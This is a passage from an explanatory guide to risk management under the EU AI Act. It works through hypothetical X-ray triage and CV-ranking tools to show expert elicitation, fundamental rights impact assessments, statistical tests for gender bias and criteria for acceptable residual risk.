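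The team can also ask how likely a scenario would have to be to matter. If the supplier's new version lowered sensitivity from 95 to 85 per cent, there would be 50 extra misses a year and, with P2 still at 10 per cent, five extra harmed patients. If nobody noticed for a whole year, one such change every two years would on average do as much harm as the tool's ordinary misses. If the provider noticed within two months, each change would harm about 0.8 patients, and it would take three changes a year to do the same harm. The team still does not know how likely such a change is, but checking the miss rate regularly would make that probability matter much less.

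Expert judgement can fill some of the remaining gaps, provided there is evidence that the experts estimate well. In *structured expert elicitation*, the organiser asks every expert the same precise question, such as "Of 100 patients with a collapsed lung who wait in the ordinary queue, how many would suffer lasting injury?" Each expert first answers alone, giving a low, a middle and a high value, so that the most senior doctor doesn't sway the others. The group then discusses the reasons for the estimates, and the experts can revise their answers.

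In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. The X-ray team could ask what share of last year's night-time scans waited more than four hours, and look it up afterwards. If an expert gives ranges meant to contain the true value nine times in ten, about nine in ten of the correct answers should fall inside them, but people's ranges are usually too narrow. The organiser can give more weight to experts who do well on the test questions, though an expert who is right about waiting times may still be wrong about injuries.

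Hospitals can check team ratings in a similar way. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two hospital teams each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with direct observation, the views of other health professionals and the hospital's incident reports. A provider could check its own ratings this way after a year of use.

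*Probabilistic risk assessment* combines these pieces. According to Jackson and colleagues, its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study combined fault trees with *event trees*, which start from one event and branch forwards according to whether each safeguard works. An event tree for the X-ray tool would start with a missed scan and branch at the queue and at the bedside. Multiplying the probabilities at those two branches, 0.4 × 0.25, gives the P2 of 10 per cent.

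Jackson and colleagues also describe a version for AI, by Wisakanto and others, that does not depend on historical failure rates. Assessors systematically review a system's capabilities and knowledge, what it can act on, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths to harm forwards and backwards, give each risk a band instead of a single number, and record their assumptions and uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues focus mainly on catastrophic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. For a system with one defined use, the team can draw most of the paths to harm on one page.

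For such a system, the most useful addition may be a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The fault tree for the X-ray tool showed that a missing flag can itself stop staff from asking for an urgent reading. A network can include this directly, with one probability that staff don't ask when they see no flag and another that they don't ask when they have no tool. The team can update both as the hospital reports how missed patients fared. However, a network requires many estimates. An event with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, and the X-ray team would have to ask the doctors again for most of them.

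## Assessing risks to fundamental rights

Harm to fundamental rights can be harder to detect than physical harm. If an X-ray tool delays a reading, doctors can examine the patient and judge how much damage the delay did. But a job applicant whom a ranking tool wrongly leaves off a shortlist gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and may never learn that software ranked weaker candidates above her. The AI Act covers this harm too, because it protects the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination, education and a fair trial.

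### How harm to rights differs from injury

Discrimination in hiring often becomes visible only when the provider compares outcomes across groups. A single woman's rejection is weak evidence, because most applicants are rejected whatever their sex. The provider can compare women and men fairly easily, but checking for ethnic bias is harder because few employers know their applicants' ethnicity and data protection law restricts collecting it.

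An AI system can reduce people's privacy even when it makes no mistakes. Software that correctly records every pause in an employee's working day intrudes more than software that misses half of them. Whether the intrusion violates the employee's rights depends on its purpose and setting, so a provider can't determine this by testing the software. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI video surveillance, which may be proportionate in an area with a lot of crime but inappropriate elsewhere.

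The harm from an unfair refusal, for instance of a benefit or a loan, grows until somebody corrects it. A family that wins its appeal after six months may already have lost its flat. The severity therefore depends partly on whether people learn why they were refused and can challenge the decision quickly, which is largely up to the office that uses the system.

### Three assessments and who must do them

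One AI system can require up to three assessments that deal with rights. The first is risk management under Article 9, which the provider usually carries out before it knows exactly who will use the system and on whom.

*Article 27* of the AI Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
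- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty covers only systems on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys a CV-ranking tool must therefore do the assessment, while a supermarket chain that buys the same product need not. A public hospital need not do one for an X-ray tool, because that tool is high-risk under product law rather than Annex III. This patchy scope may reflect the article's history. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*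 (Mantelero, 2024) describes the duty as a compromise that originated with the European Parliament, in what is primarily a product-safety law.

The deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's AI department. The office was still developing the template in mid-2026, according to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's guide, and no finished version seems to have appeared since. Deployers don't need it until December 2027. Under the Act, the template is to be a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. That could encourage deployers to reduce the assessment to a checklist, which *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European non-profit law centre ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls dangerous.

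The third assessment, the data protection impact assessment, is older. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry one out if its use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In principle the assessment covers rights other than privacy, but Mantelero and colleagues find that organisations often assess those rights badly.

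| | Risk management (Article 9) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Provider | Some deployers | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data, usually the deployer |
| X-ray tool in a public hospital | Required | Not required | Required |
| CV-ranking tool at a supermarket chain | Required | Not required | Almost certainly required |
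| CV-ranking tool at a city council | Required | Required | Almost certainly required |

The GDPR still requires the supermarket chain to consider its applicants' rights. Mantelero and colleagues expect that data protection authorities could use the GDPR to enforce rights assessments if deployers neglect Article 27.

A council that must do both a rights assessment and a data protection assessment can reuse some of the work. The original wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, provides only that the first should "complement" the second. A newer online version of *Article 27*, apparently reflecting the 2026 amendment, lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in.

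### Mantelero's model

The AI Act requires these assessments but does not explain how to rate a risk to a right. One of the few methods with published results from real systems is a model by the law professor Alessandro Mantelero. The Catalan data protection authority worked with him and several organisations to try it on cases in education, employment, health and social care. According to the authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have since adopted the model.

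The assessment has three phases. In the first, a team answers questions about the system, the people it affects, the rights at stake, the controls already in place, and whom to consult. In the second, the team rates the possible harm to each right on four scales. In the third, it chooses measures to reduce the harm, rates the harm again, and repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable.

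| Level | Probability of harm | Exposure | Gravity | Effort needed to undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely | Few of the people concerned | Minor | Little, such as time spent correcting data |
| Medium | Possible | Some | Significant | Some, with extra costs or stress |
| High | Likely | Most | Serious | A great deal, with financial loss or worse health |
| Very high | Very likely | Nearly all | Serious or even irreversible | Nobody can undo it, as with lasting illness or death |

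Exposure measures reach only among the people on whom the organisation uses the system, so a tool that ranks 30 employees can have very high exposure. The effort scale measures how reversible the harm is.

The team combines the ratings in three steps, each with a four-by-four matrix. Probability and exposure give the likelihood, gravity and effort give the severity, and likelihood and severity give the overall impact on the right being assessed. Mantelero and colleagues prefer four levels partly because, with an odd number, undecided assessors would be tempted to choose the middle one.

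This method uses three risk matrices in a row, so it shares the weaknesses that Cox and Krisper found in such matrices. Mantelero does not claim mathematical precision. In an interview with the Catalan Data Protection Authority, he explains that the levels are descriptive and that the result depends on the expert who applies them.

The main difference between the model and ordinary risk scoring is that the model does not allow a total score for the whole system. If a system has a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression, the team cannot report a medium impact overall. It can weigh a right against a competing interest, but only after rating the impact on each right separately. A university team did this for a platform that predicts which students will drop out, and accepted some intrusion into students' privacy because of the benefit to their education.

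### An employee-ranking tool in Spain

In another of the Catalan cases, a company in Spain assessed a tool for filling vacancies from its own staff. Four machine-learning models estimate how well each employee suits a vacancy. They use data such as the employee's grade, duties and productivity, and the size and type of the workplace with the vacancy. Human-resources staff see the employees in ranked order, including some who have not applied, and decide whom to choose. The company gave these ratings:

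| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Low | Very high | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Non-discrimination and gender equality | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Workers' right to information and consultation | Low | Very high | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

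The company rated the effort needed to undo discrimination as high because someone else may already have the job by the time anyone notices a wrong ranking. The only measure it added was training human-resources staff not to rely too heavily on the ranking. It attributed the low results to earlier precautions, including 144 controls from an audit guide by Spain's data protection agency.

The result for discrimination depends heavily on the "low" probability rating. The company justifies this rating by saying that it checked the system for bias and corrected for bias in the historical data, but the published case gives no selection rates for women and men, so readers cannot verify it. The team also left out the Charter right to choose an occupation and engage in work, which a ranking of candidates could affect. Mantelero and colleagues, however, present the cases as the participants wrote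 them, not as examples of best practice.

The method led to changes in two other cases. One team assessed a cancer-imaging tool that developers were training on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries. It rated the risk of discrimination as very high for patients outside Europe and proposed widening the training data. The university team stopped students from seeing their own colour-coded risk of dropping out, because the colour could cause anxiety. It also showed teachers only whole-class figures, so that they would not unconsciously stigmatise weaker students.

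### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA

The main international alternative comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has 46 member states. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance for governments and companies, and covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. It has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, consultation with the people affected, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Users can reorder the elements or apply only some of them.

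HUDERIA's four variables closely resemble Mantelero's. *Scale* is the seriousness of the harm, *scope* is its reach, *reversibility* is how far people can return to their earlier situation, and *probability* is the chance that the harm occurs. Scope also includes how long the harm lasts and how it adds up across systems. For example, an applicant whom one employer's CV-ranking tool undervalues can apply elsewhere, but the harm adds up if most employers in the area use the same tool.

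HUDERIA also includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all, such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better. A council could ask these questions before it buys anything, while it can still easily change its mind.

The Council of Europe lets HUDERIA's users choose whether to combine the four variables with numbers, a matrix or a written judgement. This makes HUDERIA easy to adapt, but two organisations' results may not be comparable. Because HUDERIA's variables are so similar to Mantelero's, a team could reasonably use HUDERIA's questions to find risks and Mantelero's scales to rate them.

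### A gap between women and men

The hypothetical CV-ranking tool illustrates what evidence could support or undermine a "low" rating for discrimination. In one year, it ranks 1,000 applications for 32 vacancies and shortlists up to five people per vacancy.

| | Applications | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Men | 600 | 108 | 18% |

The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's (12 ÷ 18 = 0.67). At the men's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 72 women, 24 more than it did.

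To check whether this could be chance, the provider can divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The overall shortlisting rate is 156 ÷ 1,000, or 15.6 per cent, so:

*z* = (0.18 − 0.12) ÷ √(0.156 × 0.844 × (1/400 + 1/600)) ≈ 2.6

If women and men had the same chance, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 100 such years, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.49 to 0.91. The calculation treats all applications as independent, although some people apply more than once and each shortlist has only five places.

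The figures don't reveal the cause. One possibility is that women and men applied for different jobs:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 36 of 360 (10%) | 36 of 360 (10%) |
| Technical jobs | 12 of 40 (30%) | 72 of 240 (30%) |

These numbers add up to the same totals, but the tool shortlists women and men at equal rates for each type of job. The overall gap arises because most women applied for the office jobs, where competition was stronger. The employer might still want to know why so few women applied for the technical jobs, but its advertisements are a more likely cause than the ranking.

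If the gap remains within each type of job, the tool may be marking down CVs with career breaks, which are more common among women. It may also have learned from past decisions by recruiters who preferred men. The provider can change the names and other signs of sex on a set of CVs, change nothing else, and see whether the ranking changes. That test would miss the effect of career breaks. To detect that effect, the provider can ask recruiters to judge a random sample of CVs without seeing names or rankings, and compare how many suitable women and suitable men the tool left out.

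The gap is not necessarily unlawful. Under the EU's Directive 2006/54/EC on equal treatment of women and men at work, an employer discriminates *directly* if it treats someone less favourably because of their sex. It discriminates *indirectly* if an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. The directive sets no threshold for unlawful gaps like the 0.8 ratio used as a rule of thumb in the United States. An employer whose tool marked down career breaks would have to show that the job requires unbroken employment, which would be difficult for most office work.

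The figures could still matter in court. If an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. A provider using Mantelero's scales could hardly rate the probability of discrimination as low without first explaining the gap.

### What the EU's rights agency found

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in December 2025, examines how organisations deal with such risks in practice. It draws on 38 interviews with experts and people who develop or use AI, and on focus groups and interviews with 18 members of the public. The researchers chose systems in use in one or more of five countries (Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) and in five fields: asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

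None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, though some also looked for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar FRA study in 2020, but this did not always lead to better assessments.

Interviewees rarely considered rights beyond privacy and non-discrimination, even when another right was central to their field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, which the Spanish company also left out.

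The precautions did not systematically match the risks that interviewees had identified. Many precautions relied on a person to check the system's output, although people tend to trust such output too much. FRA found few measures that demonstrably work, so providers had few good examples to follow.

Interviewees also disagreed about which rules applied. They sometimes classified the same system differently, perhaps because they knew different amounts about the system or the Act. One provider in the employment sector thought its product was not AI because it used no deep learning, but acknowledged that it could threaten people's rights. Another warned that "algorithms that are not AI can be just as harmful".

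FRA makes seven recommendations, which amount to the following:

- authorities should interpret the definition of AI broadly;
- the Commission should interpret the Article 6(3) exception narrowly;
- authorities should monitor how providers use that exception;
- guidance should cover privacy, equality and access to remedies in every field, and other rights where they matter;
- the Commission and governments should offer practical help with the Act, and should not weaken protection in the name of simplification;
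- they should pay for research and testing, especially for bias;
- independent supervisors should have enough money, staff and expertise.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly meet the second recommendation because they exclude systems that influence a decision from the exception.

The study is too small to estimate how common any of these practices are. The researchers interviewed participants between summer 2024 and early 2025, when the Act was new and its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so the interviewees were not breaking Article 9 or 27. Several thought the Act would help them build better systems, and some asked for templates and training. The findings are best read as a baseline, and nobody appears to have repeated the study since.

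### Can product-safety methods handle rights?

Some critics doubt that methods from product safety can deal with rights at all. Their main objection is that nobody can average rights violations or trade them against benefits. A medical regulator may accept that an X-ray tool harms a few patients if it helps many more. But if the CV-ranking tool discriminates against 24 women, the hours it saves recruiters do not make up for it. Mantelero and colleagues agree that one right cannot compensate for another, which is why their model has no total score. They still consider risk assessment useful for each right separately.

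Defenders reply that rights law involves weighing too. Under the Charter, a government may limit many rights if the law provides for the limit, the core of the right survives, and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. This answers the claim that rights allow no trade-offs, but it does not justify adding up benefits and harms. A court applying the proportionality test also considers whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim, so a CV-ranking tool could fail even if its total benefits were large. Some rights, such as human dignity, allow no balancing.

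Critics also object to who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and many of the experts on their committees work for companies. This causes little concern when they specify the strength of a lift cable, but how much unequal treatment to tolerate is a political question, and voters cannot remove a standards committee. The committees' decisions matter more because systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the legal requirements those standards cover.

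The draft standard prEN 18228 has an annex on fundamental rights, which may help engineers recognise rights they would otherwise overlook. FRA's interviews suggest they need this help. The standard also sets no acceptable level of risk, which its defenders count in its favour. But the provider then has to set the level, and a company selling the product has an even weaker claim to decide this than a standards committee does. Most providers of Annex III systems also check their own compliance. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent supervisors with expertise in rights.

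Product-safety methods seem useful for finding and measuring risks to rights, but much less useful for deciding which risks are acceptable. A hazard analysis can lead the provider of a CV-ranking tool to suspect that it ranks applicants lower for career breaks, and a test can show how much lower. Whether the employer may keep that criterion depends on what the job requires, and if an applicant sues, a court will decide.

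## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A provider that has estimated its risks and reduced the worst of them still has to decide whether to release the system. Article 9(5) of the AI Act allows this only if the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define "acceptable". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. The draft standard prEN 18228 names no levels either, so for now the provider has to set them.

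### Writing the criteria before the results

The draft standard names no levels of acceptable risk, partly because it has to cover X-ray software, CV-ranking tools and control systems for waterworks, and no single number would make sense for all of them. There is also a political reason, since the European Commission once called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility", as Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) recall in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*.

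The draft has rules about who sets the criteria and how, rather than acceptable levels of risk. CEN-CENELEC lists the policy for setting the criteria among management's responsibilities, so engineers should not choose them alone. The draft has separate processes for the criteria on individual residual risks and on the overall residual risk, an annex on the evidence behind the criteria, and advice on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Outsiders have found it hard to follow how such rules are made. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request to the Commission for more openness.

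For the X-ray tool, the provider starts from present practice. Without the tool, delayed readings harm 4 per cent of the hospital's 500 patients with a collapsed lung, or 20 a year. After talking to radiologists, night staff and patients, and before testing anything, it writes down four criteria:

- **Total limit:** delay harms at most 5 of every 500 patients with a collapsed lung.
- **Group rule:** no group of these patients runs a higher risk than it did without the tool.
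- **Margin for error:** the total limit and the group rule must hold even at the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for sensitivity.
- **Duty to improve:** the provider adds any further measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

The draft standard includes a process for a provider to update its criteria later. New medical evidence would be a good reason to do so, but a disappointing test result would not.

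### Four rules for how much is enough

Those criteria borrow from several well-known rules, which differ in when they let a provider stop reducing a risk.

| Rule | The provider may stop when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | No measure could reduce the risk further | There is nearly always one more measure |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth | Somebody has to value the harm and decide what "grossly" means |
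| No worse than current practice | People are at least as safe as they were without the system | Current practice may be poor, and an average can hide groups that lose |
| Fixed numerical limit | The risk is below a number set in advance | The provider has no reason to go further, even when it would be cheap |

A fixed limit is the easiest criterion for an outsider to check, provided it states its unit. Similar limits were normal for medical devices before 2010, when, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, manufacturers did not have to reduce risks that scored low for both probability and severity. Comparison with current practice is easy to explain to patients, but the result depends on what the system is compared with. For example, a tool that performs better than an overstretched hospital may still perform worse than a rival product.

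The rules can also be combined. In safety engineering, ALARP usually applies to a middle band of risks. Nobody may take risks above that band, whatever the benefit, and risks below it are too small to need more work. Teichmann places the AI Act's banned practices in the top band and its high-risk systems in the middle.

None of the four rules handles discrimination well. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes accepting residual risk as the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights". Teichmann expects that residual bias would probably be unacceptable if it led to systematic discrimination, because it would conflict with a legal right. On that view, the provider of the CV-ranking tool would struggle to defend such bias by showing that it was expensive to remove.

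### The trouble with "as far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the strictest rule. Providers would have had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and the text did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this is unworkable. Their best evidence comes from medical devices, where the Commission insisted on the same rule.

In 2010 the Commission objected to the device standard ISO 14971 because it treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP. ISO, working with the Commission, then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks without taking economic considerations into account. The organisations that certify devices reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer should stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep any cost analysis in a separate document, which suggests that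 companies continued to weigh costs where inspectors would not see it.

Certifiers needed a way to decide when a manufacturer had done enough, so they came to accept "state-of-the-art" measures as proof that it had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find the term so vague that it is almost circular, and suspect that it means little more than good industry practice. A note to the definition in the draft AI standard supports them by equating the state of the art with what is generally accepted as good practice. A rule that sounds strict can therefore let the companies it is meant to restrain decide how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to accept so as not to fall behind OpenAI.

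Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather ask what is reasonable. In negligence law, common-law courts consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how much precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. They illustrate the last factor with speed limits. A limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless. Cost matters to the public as well as the manufacturer, because people don't benefit from a device that is too expensive.

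This approach can sometimes be stricter than a rule that looks only at effort, because a system of little use can be unacceptable even after its provider has done everything possible to make it safe. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also don't want cost and safety to count equally. They suggest ALARP as a compromise because it excuses providers only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate, and because some practitioners require a larger disproportion as the risk grows. They also want regulators and affected people involved, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much harm is tolerable.

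### What Article 9(5) says now

Fraser and Bello y Villarino published their argument before the negotiations on the Act ended, and the final text only partly follows it. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The phrase comes from Parliament's amendments. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred it to the original wording, partly because the Commission had no record of interpreting the new phrase literally.

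But Parliament had also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and providers to weigh risk management measures against a system's potential benefits. Neither requirement is in the final version of the paragraph. This matters because Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the feasibility wording was practicable only alongside other references to reasonableness. Some of those references remain elsewhere in the European Commission's consolidated text, where Article 9 covers risks that are "reasonably foreseeable" and that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate, and provides for an "appropriate balance" among measures.

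Teichmann interprets these requirements as a standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a provider can stop reducing risk when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This is plausible, although the Act does not use the term. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which is a reason to doubt that providers can simply weigh a system's benefits against its risks.

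There is a good case for reading the paragraph more strictly. Lawmakers considered the words "reasonably judged" and left them out. The word "reasonably" in paragraph 3 limits which risks the provider must deal with, but does not obviously limit how far it must reduce them. A measure can also be technically feasible but very expensive.

The practical argument for strictness is even stronger. In a negligence case, an independent judge weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm. Under Article 9, the provider makes this decision, and if it decides against the precaution, it saves the money while patients or job applicants bear the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a serious objection. They also concede that the stricter wording might discourage companies from resolving every doubt in their own favour, and that it fits the EU's precautionary approach to new technology.

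Taken literally, though, the strict reading would require providers to keep reducing risk indefinitely, since the provider of the X-ray tool could always train the model on another 10,000 scans. The most defensible course is probably to reduce risk by default, and to reject a feasible design change because of its cost only when that cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk and the figures are on record. For the X-ray tool, medical-device law limits the duty by defining "as far as possible" as reducing risks without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

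### The order of risk controls

The draft standard, as VDE describes it, ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training last. This order makes sense because a safe design still works when new staff have not read a warning or tired staff forget it.

The provider has to check that each measure is in place and works. For example, an alarm may be installed as planned but fail to reduce the risk because nobody is in the room to hear it.

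| Kind of measure | Example for the X-ray tool | How to test whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Retrain the model with more bedside scans | Run it on new scans from every group, and check that no other group does worse than before |
| Protective measure | Sound an alarm when any scan has waited too long | Put unflagged test scans in the queue at different hours, time how soon somebody opens them, and count the alarms |
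| Information and training | Teach staff that "unflagged" does not mean "healthy" | Give trained and untrained staff the same invented patient, and compare how many ask for an urgent reading |

Providers leave training untested more often than any other measure. An attendance list shows that the provider delivered the course, but not what attendees do when the system does not flag a breathless patient.

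### Human oversight as a control

Many providers rely on a person to catch the system's errors. The AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Teichmann gives the example of biometric identification by the police, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The evidence from practice in the interviews by the EU's rights agency is not encouraging, but the agency did not measure what share of errors reviewers catch, so providers have to measure that themselves.

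For the X-ray tool, human review is much more useful against false alarms than against misses. A radiologist who opens a falsely flagged scan sees a healthy lung and moves on, losing only a few minutes. If the tool misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist will probably recognise it, but only on reaching the scan, after the harmful wait is over. Only the staff at the bedside can catch the miss in time, and they have no alert from the tool to question.

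By the earlier estimate, *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, could double the risk to missed patients. Adding a second person helps less than it seems to, because the same screen may mislead both. If two people each catch 75 per cent of errors independently, about 6 per cent get past both, but up to 25 per cent do if the two people are reassured by the same screen.

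The provider can plant errors to measure how often staff catch them. It might stage 40 invented urgent cases without flags and count how often someone asks for an urgent reading. If staff ask in 30 of them, the catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 per cent. The true rate on an ordinary night is probably lower, because people who know about an exercise pay more attention. Staff also need the time and authority to act on the errors they catch. If a nurse spots a missed case but cannot reach a radiologist, the risk to the patient remains.

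### The X-ray tool before and after

With the tool, radiologists read flagged scans quickly, so delay harms only 0.5 per cent of the 475 patients whose collapsed lung the tool catches, but 10 per cent of the 25 patients it misses. If the hospital also limits how long any scan may wait, the risk to missed patients falls back to 4 per cent, as the last column of the table shows.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Harmed a year without the tool | With the tool | With the tool and a waiting limit |
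|---|---|---|---|
| 475 whom the tool flags | 19 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 25 whom the tool misses | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| All 500 | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The tool prevents about three-quarters of the harm even without the waiting limit. Delay would have to harm about 70 per cent of the missed patients before the total returned to 20, so the tool still reduces harm unless the estimate is badly wrong. But the 25 missed patients are worse off with the tool, because flagged scans, many of them false alarms, now go ahead of theirs, and staff worry less about a scan without a flag.

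This would arguably not matter if nobody could predict which patients the tool would miss. Each of the 500 would then be exchanging a 4 per cent risk for one of about 1 per cent, which nearly everybody would accept. But the misses are partly predictable, because the tool misses 15 in 100 collapsed lungs on bedside scans and only 2.5 in 100 on the others.

The hospital has about 100 bedside cases a year. The earlier section assumed that delay harms 14 per cent of missed bedside patients and 4 per cent of other missed patients. If every patient's risk was 4 per cent before the tool, these figures imply that it falls to about 2.5 per cent for bedside patients and 0.6 per cent for the rest. Both groups gain on average, but bedside patients gain less and bear all the extra harm from misses.

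Their gain is also uncertain. If *s* is the tool's sensitivity on bedside scans, the risk to a bedside patient is:

*s* × 0.5% + (1 − *s*) × 14%

This equals the old risk of 4 per cent when *s* is about 74 per cent. In the test, the interval for bedside sensitivity ran from 74 to 92 per cent, so the results can't rule out that the tool does nothing for these patients or even harms them slightly. The tool therefore doesn't meet the group rule with its margin for error. A larger test might settle the matter. If the tool again caught 85 per cent, this time with 240 bedside scans instead of 60, the interval would be about 80 to 89 per cent.

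The margin for error also affects the total. The best estimate of 4.9 is within the limit of 5, but at the lower end of the interval for all scans, the tool misses about 40 patients a year and the total is 6.3. A provider that had not said in advance which figure counts could have used the best estimate and released the tool.

The waiting limit solves both problems. Even with 40 misses, the total would be only 3.9. Missed patients would face the same 4 per cent risk as before, so misses could not leave any group of patients with a collapsed lung worse off, however low the tool's sensitivity for that group. The limit would spare about 1.5 patients a year, whereas a model good enough to halve the misses would spare about 1.2 without the limit. A provider can therefore use the ranking of controls to decide where to start looking, but not to determine which measure will prevent the most harm.

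The duty to improve still requires the provider to consider what else it could do. If the waiting limit costs the hospital €30,000 a year in interruptions and extra work, or €20,000 for each patient spared, it is plainly worth it. A second model from another supplier might catch 5 of the remaining 25 misses. Each catch lowers a patient's risk from 4 to 0.5 per cent, so the model would spare 0.175 patients a year. If it cost €35,000 a year, that would be €200,000 for each patient spared. Whether this is *grossly* disproportionate depends on how many of those patients would otherwise die, and ALARP sets no exact threshold.

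### Judging the risks together

The overall residual risk needs its own criterion because a system can pass the test for each individual hazard and still be too dangerous. If the X-ray tool had 40 hazards and each harmed one patient every five years, each might look acceptable alone, but together they would harm eight patients a year. Without an overall criterion, a provider could also get around the limit on individual hazards by dividing one large hazard into several small ones, such as by listing misses separately for each make of X-ray machine.

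Adding up the estimates is a start, but it leaves out how risks affect one another. False alarms, waiting-time alarms and ordinary telephone calls all take up the same radiologist's attention. The provider can test for this by running all the measures together during a busy shift.

The total must also include harm to people who get none of the benefit. The 3.4 harmed patients all have collapsed lungs, but a patient with a perforated bowel also waits behind the flagged scans, and the tool will never move that patient forward. The provider can estimate this harm by comparing waiting times for other urgent conditions before and after a trial, and the estimate could change the decision. The waiting limit should help these patients as well.

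An acceptable total risk does not stay acceptable forever. Teichmann points out that, as the state of the art advances, a competent provider would remove residual risks that nobody could have removed before. If rival tools become as accurate on bedside scans as on other scans, 15 misses in 100 will be much harder to defend.

### Accuracy, fairness and explainability

Measures that reduce one risk can increase another. The provider of the X-ray tool could lower the threshold for bedside scans only, to catch more of the collapsed lungs the tool now misses there. Bedside patients would then have more false alarms than other patients. Unless the model becomes equally good at reading both kinds of scan, the provider generally cannot equalise both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Equal miss rates are fairly clearly the priority here, because missing a collapsed lung is much worse than raising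 a false alarm.

Equalising sensitivity can also be harmful if the provider does it by making the tool worse for patients who don't need a bedside scan. If the tool's sensitivity for these patients fell to 85 per cent, to match its sensitivity for bedside patients, it would miss 60 of the 400 instead of 10. Even with the waiting limit, this would harm 1.75 more patients a year without helping any bedside patients.

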